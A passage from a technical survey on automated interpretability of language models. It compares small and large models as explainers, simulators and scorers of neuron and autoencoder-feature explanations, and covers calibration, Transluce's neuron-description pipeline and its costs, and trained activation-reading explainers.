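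Puri and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of small models on this kind of judgment. They asked each model to rate whether a text expresses a concept clearly, partly or not at all, and used GPT-4o's ratings of 287,715 texts as the reference. The first three rows show the percentage of texts on which each model agreed with GPT-4o, for each of the three ratings GPT-4o gave.

| Measure (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | GPT-4o mini |
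|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not expressed | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| Partly expressed | 22.1 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Clearly expressed | 20.9 | 70.3 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 79.3 |
| Valid answers | 8.8 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

The label on the last row, "Valid", suggests that its figures are the share of answers in a usable format. Puri and colleagues' caption describes them as the share of texts classified correctly, but that can't be right for the 1B model, because its 8.8% is lower than its agreement in any of the three classes. If the row does show usable answers, the 1B model failed to give a usable rating more than nine times out of ten, and its other results describe only the few answers that remained.

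The 3B model is far better, recognizing 70% of the texts that clearly express a concept. Puri and colleagues consider it viable for telling the two extreme classes apart, but conclude that models below 8 billion parameters are probably not good enough for the best results. Every model has difficulty with partial expression. The responsiveness and purity scores leave out texts rated as partially expressing a concept, so disagreement about those texts affects the scores less.

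Even with 82% agreement on texts that don't express the concept, the 8B model would produce about 44,000 wrong ratings, because there are 243,233 of those texts. Only 19,716 texts clearly express the concept. Some of the wrong ratings would be "partly expressed" and drop out, but the rest would count as examples of a concept that isn't there. The same calculation gives about 27,000 wrong ratings for the 70B model and 16,000 for GPT-4o mini.

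The imbalance also makes overall agreement a poor measure of a scorer, because a program that rated every text "not expressed" would agree with GPT-4o 84.5% of the time. The reference ratings themselves come from a model, so they may favor GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company.

### A scorer with 400 million parameters

The smallest scorer in Paulo and colleagues' study is the embedding model, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to the explanation. It doesn't generate answers, so it can't make formatting errors. Testing a feature on 100 texts takes about 4,000 input tokens, less than a quarter of what detection needs. Scoring 100,000 features this way would have cost about $50 at 2024 prices.

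Embedding scores don't agree well with human judgment. People rated 81 explanations against at least five texts each, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. Embedding is clearly behind the other three methods, but the order of those three is uncertain with so few explanations.

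The embedding method's errors seem to come mainly from comparing general meaning, rather than from the size of the embedding model. Paulo and colleagues tried an embedding model with 7 billion parameters and found no significant improvement, though they consider the question under-investigated. One feature in the study fires on "plus" in phrases like the cost of a unit "plus installation", and its explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions. A simulator correctly picked out "plus" and scored 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, below chance, because a sentence about installation costs has little to do with logical operators.

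An explanation about words that indicate movement or a sequence of events had the opposite result. Its embedding score was fairly high, at 0.74, because most of the activating sentences mention motion. But the simulator marked "waited" as activating and missed "to close down", the phrase where the feature fires, so it scored 0.04.

Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to separate clearly bad explanations from good ones before using more compute on either. That seems reasonable for features about a topic, but it risks discarding good explanations of features that depend on a particular word or on grammar.

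### Why a weak simulator understates a good explanation

If a simulator's mistakes are random, their effect on the score is easy to calculate.

Let a be the true activation and s the prediction that an ideal reader would make from the explanation, and let r be the correlation between them. A weaker simulator predicts s + e, where the error e is unrelated to both a and s. The error leaves the covariance with a unchanged but increases the variance of the predictions. If the variance of e is λ times the variance of s, then

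observed score = r / √(1 + λ)

If the ideal correlation is 0.60 and the noise has half the variance of the ideal prediction (λ = 0.5), the observed score is 0.60/√1.5, or about 0.49. If the noise has as much variance as the ideal prediction, the score falls to 0.42. Testing on more texts doesn't help, because the observed score converges to the lower value. Averaging several predictions for the same token would help if their errors were independent. Averaging four would reduce λ from 0.5 to 0.125 and raise the score from 0.49 to 0.57.

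If Claude's median of 0.33 were free of noise, the same formula would give a λ of about 0.3 for Llama 70B, whose median is 0.29, and about 0.6 for Llama 8B, whose median is 0.26. Claude's predictions surely contain some noise too, so these figures only describe the extra noise relative to Claude.

Yes-or-no scores shrink in a similar way, toward 0.5 instead of 0. If a scorer randomly flips one answer in ten, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth, so a balanced accuracy of 0.76 becomes 0.71.

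Random noise lowers every score by the same factor, so the better of two explanations still tends to score higher, but the gap between them narrows. Explanations that should score 0.60 and 0.50 would score 0.49 and 0.41. A study that compares large and small explainers with a weak simulator will therefore understate how much worse the small explainers are.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they can give a precise explanation the same score as a vague one. For example, suppose "stop" appears four times in a 100-token text, and the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" fires on two of them. Given the full rule, a strong simulator marks the right two tokens and scores 1.00. Given only "the word stop", it marks all four and scores 0.70. A weak simulator that responds to the word "stop" but ignores the condition would mark all four tokens in both cases, so both explanations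 would score 0.70.

### Whether calibration could correct the scores

EleutherAI found that the size of the scorer affects both detection and fuzzing scores, even when the explanation is the same. But scores from scorers of different sizes correlate, and the researchers suggest that one could estimate a calibration curve. This would involve scoring a sample of explanations with both a small and a large model, fitting a curve that converts the small model's scores into the large model's, and then scoring the rest with the small model.

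If the small model's errors are mostly random noise, its scores should still be usable for comparing averages. Choi and colleagues' results fit this well. A prompted Llama 70B gave their automated descriptions an average simulation score of 0.38 and a person's descriptions 0.34, while an 8B simulator fine-tuned for the task gave 0.61 and 0.55. The 70B model's average is 0.62 times the 8B simulator's in both cases, so a single multiplier would convert one simulator's averages into the other's. The gap between the two simulators also shows that a simulation score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

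Paulo and colleagues' results fit less well. On 100 features, they replaced Llama 70B with Claude as the simulator and checked how well simulation scores correlated with the other scores. The correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, with detection from 0.31 to 0.38, and with embedding from 0.14 to 0.21. If Claude had only removed random noise from the scores, all three correlations should have risen by roughly the same percentage. Instead, each rose by 0.06 or 0.07, which is an increase of 9%, 23% and 50% respectively. The sample is small, but this suggests that Claude's scores also reflect something that Llama's don't, which no curve fitted to Llama's scores could add. The two explanations of "stop" are an extreme case, because any curve would convert both scores of 0.70 into the same number.

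Calibrating the score of an individual feature is harder still. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, repeatedly drew new sets of activating examples, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For detection, the share was 18% in one subject model and 7% in the other, while for simulation it was indistinguishable from zero or slightly negative. A curve that corrects for a weak scorer would not remove the rest of the variation. But a scorer that needs little compute makes it practical to repeat the test on several draws and average the results.

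A simulator's individual predictions can also be calibrated, and the limits are clearer here. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used Llama 3 8B to predict feature activations in one layer of Pythia-160M, a model 50 times smaller. The features came from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. It has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose then put the simulated activations back into Pythia and measured how much worse it became at predicting text.

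The raw predictions were far too high and far too frequent. Llama correctly identified only about 80% of inactive features, which leaves more than 6,000 false alarms for 32 real activations. Even at 99% there would be more than 300. To correct this, Paulo and Belrose adjusted each feature's predictions so that their overall distribution matched that of the true activations. If F is the share of predictions below a given value and G is the same for true activations, a prediction x becomes

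x′ = G⁻¹(F(x))

A prediction at the 99.9th percentile of the simulator's predictions for a feature becomes the activation at the 99.9th percentile of that feature's true values. Most true values are zero, so most predictions also become zero.

This correction helped a great deal, but Pythia still did about as badly as when the researchers replaced the block's output with zeros. The correction removed many false alarms but also many correct detections. Because it changes the size of the predictions but not their order, it can't help when the simulator rates a text where the feature is inactive above one where it is active.

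Paulo and Belrose blame the explanations more than the simulator, because the explanations are not specific enough about where a feature is inactive. EleutherAI's experiment on Gemma 2 9B supports this view. Even when a "yes" required 99.9% confidence, the simulator marked about 170 features as active when only about 50 were, and it missed almost all of those 50. Including the explanation's own fuzzing score in the prompt helped most. It raised the share of active features that Llama 8B recognized from 42% to 58%, a much larger gain than from switching to the 70B model.

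## Training a small model to explain neurons

The explainers so far all work from a prompt, and the smallest ones score lower partly because they follow instructions poorly. Training on good explanations might fix that, but these are scarce because people write them slowly and even a strong model's first attempt is often vague. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce had a model write many explanations of each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's real activations. They then trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters on the explanations they kept.

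### Many guesses for each neuron

The subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two terms,

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

where z is the list of numbers entering the MLP block and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The second term can have either sign, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore described each neuron twice, once from the texts with its highest activations and once from those with its lowest. One neuron is most negative on texts about places like Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on texts that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

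The texts came from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages. The researchers split them into three equal parts, one each for writing explanations, choosing among those explanations, and final testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate explanations for each sign of 2,000 neurons. Each prompt contained a different selection of 10 to 20 texts and one worked example from a pool, so that the candidates would vary.

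Five candidate explanations for one neuron had simulation scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The second-best mentioned capital letters, and the other three were vague phrases about technical terms or reliability. With only one attempt, the explainer would probably have produced a low-scoring explanation.

Some prompt changes help a one-shot explainer but hurt here. Adding worked examples lowered the score of the best candidate, whereas Puri and colleagues got better explanations with 20 examples than with none. Choi and colleagues suspect that extra examples make the candidates less varied, but the examples hurt even when there was only one candidate, so reduced variety can't be the only reason. The two studies also had different results on how to show activations. Choi and colleagues got higher scores by putting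 brackets around the strongest tokens, while Puri and colleagues got slightly higher scores by giving the numbers.

### A simulator that outputs activations directly

Scoring 50 explanations to choose the best takes 50 times as much work as scoring one, and a prompted simulator was too slow for this. The simulator has to be a large model to do the task from instructions alone, and even the all-at-once prompt is long because it adds a separator and a placeholder to every token.

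Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a neuron's activations from a much shorter prompt, which contains only the explanation followed by the text, with no instructions or worked examples. After reading each token, the fine-tuned simulator outputs a number from 0 to 10 as its prediction for the activation on that token, instead of predicting the next token. One pass gives a prediction for every token. The simulator can't use later tokens in a prediction, but it doesn't need them because the neuron's real activation also depends only on the current token and earlier ones.

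Training the simulator requires explanations paired with true activations, and the explanations should be accurate. A wrong explanation teaches the simulator to predict activity that has nothing to do with the words it was given. Since no large set of accurate explanations existed, the researchers trained in two stages:

1. They took 2,109 neurons and, for each sign, 25 texts. They paired each text with a randomly chosen candidate explanation, good or bad, and trained an initial simulator on the resulting 105,450 pairs.
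2. They used this simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 new neurons. They paired each winner with 5 of the 25 texts and trained the final simulator on those pairs.

The initial simulator only had to rank candidates well enough to provide cleaner data for the final simulator. Each set of 25 texts contains 20 with the neuron's strongest activations in the held-out data and 5 random ones. The simulation score pools the tokens of all 25.

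A simulator trained this way could learn to ignore the explanation and guess from the text alone, as prompted models can do on the related task in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Choi and colleagues' simulator uses the explanation, since the five candidates for the "stab" neuron got very different scores on the same texts. But the researchers point out that fine-tuning may teach the simulator connections between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and selection would then favor explanations that are less useful to people.

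### From GPT-4o-mini to an 8B explainer

Choi and colleagues next used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, to get good explanations from fewer attempts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of the 50 candidates for each of the 2,000 neurons. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for each sign of every neuron in the subject, and the researchers put the best of these in a public database. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

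The average score of the best candidate rises with the number of candidates, k, along a curve very close to a power law. With s∞ for the limit that the score approaches,

s(k) = s∞ − b·k⁻ᶜ

where b and c are positive constants. A curve fitted to scores for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. Each doubling of k closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the first few extra candidates help far more than the last few.

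A mix of easy and hard neurons could produce this shape. If a single candidate has probability p of finding the neuron's pattern, at least one of k candidates finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 25 candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72% when p = 0.05 and 2.5% when p = 0.001. The easy neurons are explained early, and later gains come slowly from the hard ones.

Distillation raised scores at every number of candidate explanations. The original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned version's score with 50. The 8B explainer then scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini it had learned from. This can happen because a student model trains only on its teacher's best attempts. However, the scores came from the same simulator used to select the training data, so they don't establish that the 8B model's explanations are better in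 other respects.

### Cost and quality

The database covers all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Writing the candidate explanations took about 51 billion input tokens and cost $15,951. Scoring them took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. The total is about $0.046 per neuron, or less than a tenth of a cent per candidate. This excludes the cost of training the models and collecting the activating texts.

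These descriptions come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, not the 8B explainer. Choi and colleagues used it because they could process the neurons faster through OpenAI's API than on the GPUs they had. The cost and the comparison with human descriptions therefore apply to this larger pipeline, although the 8B explainer's simulation score is at least as high.

For the human comparison, the researchers had four experts try the task and chose the one with the highest scores, who was also a co-author. This expert described 100 random neurons using the same texts the explainer saw, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. The expert could check a description's score and revise it, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. On new texts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

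The fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions in the automated style, which may have favored the automated descriptions. With a prompted Llama 70B as the simulator, their lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, and they scored higher for 65 neurons. The automated system also had 25 attempts to the person's three. By this measure, the pipeline does about as well as a careful person with a few minutes per neuron, and perhaps slightly better.

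### High simulation scores and low purity

Puri and colleagues tested the database's descriptions on 1,000 random neurons from one layer of the same subject model. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning that some of the texts that activated the neuron most strongly were unrelated to the description. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

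The researchers also generated descriptions of these neurons with an ordinary prompted explainer. These descriptions scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which rewarded only simulation score.

For example, suppose a neuron fires on one token in each of its 20 strongest held-out texts and doesn't fire in the 5 random texts. Each text has 65 tokens. The token it fires on is a legal term in 12 texts and something unrelated in the other 8. If a simulator is given the explanation "legal terms" and marks exactly the 12 legal tokens, it scores 0.77, well above the database's average, even though the explanation misses 40% of the neuron's activity. If the 8 unrelated texts have slightly higher activations than the legal ones, purity on these texts is only 0.41.

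The comparison somewhat favors Puri and colleagues' own descriptions, because they had improved their prompts using the same evaluation framework. They also tested on a different collection of texts from the one used for the database. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which limits how pure any short description can be. But this can't fully explain the low purity of the database's descriptions, because Puri and colleagues' descriptions of the same neurons were purer.

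Noise in the simulation scores could explain another part of the result. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating texts, the ten features with the highest scores did not reliably overlap with the top ten from another draw. A top tenth chosen by simulation score may therefore include neurons that scored high by chance, which would explain why clarity and responsiveness barely improved, but not why purity fell.

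Choi and colleagues' scores seem more stable. For 100 neurons, scores on the texts used for selection and on fresh texts were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average. Choi and colleagues' top texts probably varied less because they took each neuron's strongest texts from a very large collection, while van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 short sequences.

Purity matters a great deal when someone sees a neuron fire and looks up its description, because a low-purity description can name a concept that is absent from the prompt. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the Transluce descriptions to classify what is active while the model handles moral questions, but it did not check individual descriptions on those prompts. Choi and colleagues had seen such mismatches in their own tool, where "bible" neurons fired on texts unrelated to the Bible.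 They concluded that the descriptions needed to be more precise and that the scoring should measure precision, and so largely conceded the objection Puri and colleagues later raised.

### Later trained explainers

One response is to train on a different measure. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator with the subject model. The explainer writes several candidate explanations for a feature, and another model writes texts to fit each one. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation in the subject model on any of those texts. Training then raises the probability of the best candidate relative to a plausible one that scored clearly lower, and a second round repeats this with candidates from the improved explainer.

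The explainer was first trained to imitate Neuronpedia's standard labels. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, those labels had a generative accuracy of 34%, meaning that about a third of the texts written from them strongly activated the labeled feature. The trained explainer reached 58%, compared with 54% for labels from GPT-5 and 56% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The explainer takes a feature's direction as input instead of example texts, but the same reward could be used to train one that takes texts.

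Because the reward uses real activations, the explainer can't exploit a simulator's quirks. It can still score well with an explanation that is too narrow, because one strong activation is enough. One explanation described film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text written from it activated the feature four times as strongly as the previous highest on record. The feature may also fire on "Hates" outside film titles, but the reward would not penalize the explanation for omitting that. He et al. did not measure purity, which is whether a feature fires only on what its explanation describes.

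*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reused the Transluce explainer and simulator for a new task, describing which input tokens cause a group of neurons to fire. It tested eight groups that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The best of 20 automated descriptions scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for an expert's descriptions. This is a good result for a model trained on a somewhat different task, but it covers only eight groups, and the scores again come from the fine-tuned simulator.

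In a larger run, the simulator scored some barely readable descriptions above the other candidates for their group. One starts with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. A person therefore could not safely use the top-scoring descriptions without reading them.

### Training a specialist for a much larger subject

These results don't show that a small trained explainer can handle a large subject. The 8B explainer and its subject started out as the same model, so they were the same size. The explainer also learned from descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, which gave better explanations than Llama 3.1 8B when both were prompted. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o-mini's size. An 8B model might not have reached the same quality by selecting among its own guesses.

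The most direct test would be to apply the existing explainer and simulator to Llama 3.1 70B or 405B, which are 9 and 50 times their size. This would be inexpensive to start, because neither needs retraining and the explainer's weights are freely available as Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer*. The simulator outputs one number per token, so it has to split text into tokens exactly as the subject does, and both larger Llama models split text the same way as the 8B model. Arora and colleagues ran into this requirement with Qwen3 32B, for which no fine-tuned explainer and simulator existed, and used the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

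Explaining a model from another family would require a new simulator, and probably a new explainer. Training them takes a modest amount of data. Choi and colleagues used about 4,000 neurons for the simulator and 8,000 for the 8B explainer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a simulator for autoencoder features. Their explainer, which reads activations directly, reached most of its final performance with about 1,000 labeled features per layer.

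Labeling every neuron would cost more, but not in proportion to the subject's size. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million neurons (126 layers of 53,248), 15 times as many as the 8B model, although it has 50 times as many parameters. At $0.046 each, describing them would cost about $309,000. Running 10 billion tokens through the 405B model to collect activating texts would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or very roughly 18,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $32,000 at the hourly price Choi and colleagues paid. Labeling autoencoder features would cost more than labeling neurons because there are more of them. The set Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 4.2 million features, nine times the model's number of neurons.

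It is less clear whether the training signal would remain useful for a larger subject. Selection can only choose among explanations the explainer proposes, and a larger subject may have more neurons for which p is close to zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that scores from the original GPT-4 method fell for larger subjects. A lab could use its strongest model to propose explanations for the few thousand neurons that training requires, and use the small explainer for the rest.

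The simulator would still be a bottleneck. Suppose a neuron in a frontier model fires on mathematical proofs that contain an error. An 8B simulator that can't tell a flawed proof from a sound one would predict the same activity for both, so the correct explanation would score no higher than "mathematical proofs". Selection would then often discard the correct explanation, and the trained explainer would learn to give the vaguer one. To avoid this, the training scores would have to come from a model that can recognize the concept, or from the subject's response to new texts that such a model writes.

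## Small models that read activations directly

An explainer that works from example texts is shown only where a feature fires and has to infer what the feature represents. Alternatively, researchers can insert a vector from inside the subject model into the explainer's own activations and prompt the explainer to describe what it means. This method doesn't need activating texts for each feature, and it could reveal information that is present in the subject's activations but not evident from the text. The drawback is that a small explainer has to interpret a vector from a different model.

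The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a vector v from the subject. It can be the whole list of numbers for one token between two layers, the difference between two such lists, or the direction of one autoencoder feature. The length of the list is the model's width.
2. Convert the vector to the explainer's format. In the simplest case, a learned matrix W turns v into u = Wv, which has the explainer's width. An explainer built from the subject itself can use v as it is.
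3. Insert the result at a placeholder token in the explainer's prompt. Some methods replace the activation h at that token. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead add the vector after scaling it to the same length as h, which gives h′ = h + ‖h‖ · u / ‖u‖.
4. Let the explainer continue the prompt as usual. Its answer is the explanation.

### Self-explanation without training

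The simplest version uses the subject model as its own explainer, with no conversion or training. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and put a feature's direction in place of the "X".

The explanations depended heavily on how strongly the researchers inserted the direction. The model gave contradictory explanations if the direction was too weak and generic ones, about words or phrases that refer to something, if it was too strong. For each feature, the researchers generated 32 explanations at different strengths and shortlisted three, favoring strengths at which the model's later activations resembled the feature and the first word of the answer was fairly certain.

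Llama 70B classified about half of the self-explanations as agreeing with Neuronpedia's existing labels. The researchers then checked 100 disagreements by hand. When an explanation only had to get the general meaning right, the self-explanation alone was correct for 33 features and the existing label alone for 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written each one from a few examples.

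Self-explanation did worst on features that depend on spelling. For a feature that fires on words starting with "Char", the model produced definitions that fit "charity" or "charming", which didn't reveal the shared spelling. Asking the model to repeat the word instead of defining it helped.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li and colleagues trained explainers for this task, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main subject. The training data pairs the directions of the subject's autoencoder features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the explainer learns to write the label when given the direction in place of a word. The researchers held out 50 features per layer, 1,550 in all.

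They also tested two kinds of vector that were absent from the explainers' training data. One was the full activation on a token of web text. The other was the difference between activations on two matched factual sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

GPT-4.1 mini rated how well each explanation agreed with the feature's label, from 0 to 1. The other three columns are simulation scores. The nearest-neighbor baseline copies the label of the most similar training feature. In the untrained baseline, the subject model explains its own features, using the best of five insertion strengths.

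| Explainer | Agreement with label | Features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
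| Nearest neighbor | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Untrained subject | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The 8B model explained its own internals better than the 70B model explained them, though the better 70B version came close on autoencoder features. The gap was much wider on full activations, where the 70B model did worse than copying the nearest label. The 70B model had evidently learned to handle the kind of vector it was trained on, but not to read the 8B model's activations in general.

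The labels scored only 0.43 in simulation, slightly below the explainer trained on them. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had rated 0 and attributed about 44% to poor labels and about 28% to unexplained errors by the explainer.

### Why similarity mattered more than size

A model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained for the same job, an advantage Li and colleagues call privileged access. They suggest that the similarity between the two models' activations matters more than the explainer's size. Activations from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were 97% similar on the same texts, compared with 21% for the 70B model after projection and about 0% for Qwen3-8B.

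The projection is the matrix W from step 2. A random one starts with no relation between the two models and has to learn it while the explainer learns to write labels. For the pretrained version, the researchers first ran ordinary text through both models and chose W to minimize the distance

‖h_explainer − W h_subject‖

between the explainer's activation and the converted one. This raised the 70B model's agreement with the labels from 0.64 to 0.74 and multiplied its score on full activations by 2.7.

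The random projection was also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues trained it, like the 70B model, with LoRA. This method changes each weight matrix only by adding a matrix built from far fewer numbers, so the projection probably kept much of its random starting point. The comparison between the two 70B rows may therefore exaggerate how much pretraining would help if W were free to change.

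The similarity figures are also hard to interpret across model families. If two models stored the same numbers in a different order, their measured similarity would be close to zero, even though a simple matrix could convert one into the other perfectly. Qwen3-8B has the same width as the subject but received only a random projection. Its low scores could mean that it represents text differently, or just that the projection was a poor conversion. The subject's privileged access to its own activations in this experiment may largely be the advantage of not needing a conversion.

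Similarity to the subject was not enough either. With Gemma 2 9B as the subject, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 0.57 for agreement with the labels, while the subject itself scored only 0.43. Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly smaller, scored 0.34, barely above the 0.33 for copying a neighbor's label.

An explainer from another family also needs more labels. With about 1,000 labeled features per layer, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final agreement score, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35%. This makes a small explainer less attractive, because someone has to produce good labels for every new subject model before training can start.

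### One explainer for several subjects

A good conversion might let researchers reuse a trained explainer without new labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAEVerbalizer* with Gemma 3 models of 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. They first trained each model to explain its own autoencoder features. They inserted each feature's direction at the layer it came from, on the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, and trained only the parts of the model after that layer.

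The researchers filtered Neuronpedia's labels heavily before using them. When they checked 200 features by hand, only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. They scored an explanation as correct if a judge model rated it as agreeing with a filtered label, and the judge accepted broader, narrower and closely associated concepts. The results therefore cover the easier features under a lenient standard.

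Agreement was 20% for the 1B model, 33% for the 4B and 48% for the 27B on 12,000 labeled features from about a quarter of the way through each model. Each model explained its own features, so differences between the features may account for part of the trend. Agreement was lower in later layers, falling to 4% near the end of the 1B model. Few layers remain at that point to turn the vector into words, so inserting the vector early, as Li and colleagues did, may work better for a small explainer.

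Meng and colleagues then used the 27B explainer on the two smaller models. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a map A(x) = Wx + b from the smaller one's activations to the larger one's. A feature is a direction added to an activation h, so its converted form is the change it causes in the output:

A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

| Subject | Its own explainer | 27B explainer with a map |
|---|---|---|
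| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |

The 27B explainer reached 52% on its own features after training on 48,000 labels. Through the map, it was hardly better than the 1B model at explaining the 1B model's features, and worse than the 4B model at explaining the 4B model's. Difficulty alone can't account for the 4B result, because the much smaller 4B model explained more of those features without a map. The map seems to have lost some of the information the explainer needed.

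This was also the easier direction, because both maps went from a small model to one with far more capacity. The researchers did not try a small explainer on the 27B model's features.

### Explainers smaller than their subjects

Llama-3.1-70B has a width of 8,192 and Llama-3.1-8B a width of 4,096. A matrix that maps the larger model's activations to the smaller model's width must send at least 4,096 independent directions to zero. Similarly, a map that keeps only the first two of three numbers gives the same result for (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5). If two features of the subject differ only in what the map discards, no explainer can use the map's output to tell them apart.

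Fitting the matrix to ordinary text limits how much information is lost, since it preserves whatever varies most. But the fit may not preserve features that rarely fire, because they contribute almost nothing to the average error, and these are often the features an overseer would most want to find.

A more elaborate converter can avoid compressing everything into one short vector. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) turns each activation into a series of soft tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words in the explainer's prompt. The converter first learns to help the explainer reproduce the subject's input text. The two then train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about input texts of at most 64 tokens. Each layer of each subject needs its own converter.

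The default converter for a 4B explainer is itself a substantial network, with 241 million parameters. In tests of a simpler design, adding a narrow middle layer gave slightly worse results, which suggests that compressing the activation lost some information.

The 4B explainer, Qwen3-4B, read activations from four subject models in other families. The researchers scored its answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference. The scores were 0.354 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.355 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.369 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B. The explainer scored highest on the largest subject, so a size ratio of 8.5 clearly didn't prevent it from reading the activations. Because the subjects also differ in many other ways, the scores don't show that larger models are easier to read in general.

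The explainer's own size mattered more. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, a 0.6B explainer scored 0.323, the 4B and 8B explainers scored about 0.37, and a 14B explainer scored 0.388. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 when it explained its own activations, only slightly above the 4B explainer.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested size ratios of up to 40, with a 0.6B explainer reading Mistral Small 24B. The explainer receives the activation on the last token of a short text and tries to reconstruct the text. Another model, Qwen3-32B, uses only this reconstruction to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, then grades the answers against the original.

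The researchers first train the explainer to copy the source text. They then sample eight reconstructions of each text, score them, and train the explainer to prefer the best over the worst. They repeat this for several rounds. The table shows the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Mistral Small 24B as the subject.

| Explainer | Copying only | One preference round | Selected later round |
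|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (the subject) | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 |

After the same basic training, the smaller explainers did worse than the subject model reading itself. With more preference training, the 4B model overtook the subject, and the 0.6B model surpassed the subject's starting performance. The subject's privileged access to its own internals therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on smaller explainers, at least for this task. Larger explainers still did better when training was equal. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, results improved steadily from 0.6B to 24B, both before and after one round of preference training.

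The final scores are probably too high for all the explainers, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the grades. Many of the later outputs were also badly repetitive. In 30% of the 4B model's reconstructions and 56% of the subject's own, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. The 4B model's lead may be partly due to this failure in the subject's training.

Small explainers also save compute here. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, training a 4B explainer for one pass through the data took 14 GPU hours, compared with 34 for training a 12B subject to explain itself. The subject only has to run once, to record its activations, and doesn't need to stay in memory.

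### Reading the activation or guessing from context

The two tests with the smallest explainers mostly reward recovering the subject's input, which an overseer usually already has. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this is the usual objection to activation-reading explainers. An explainer trained to predict the text around an activation can do well by rewriting that text, without reporting anything else the subject computed. It can also guess based on what texts and questions usually look like.

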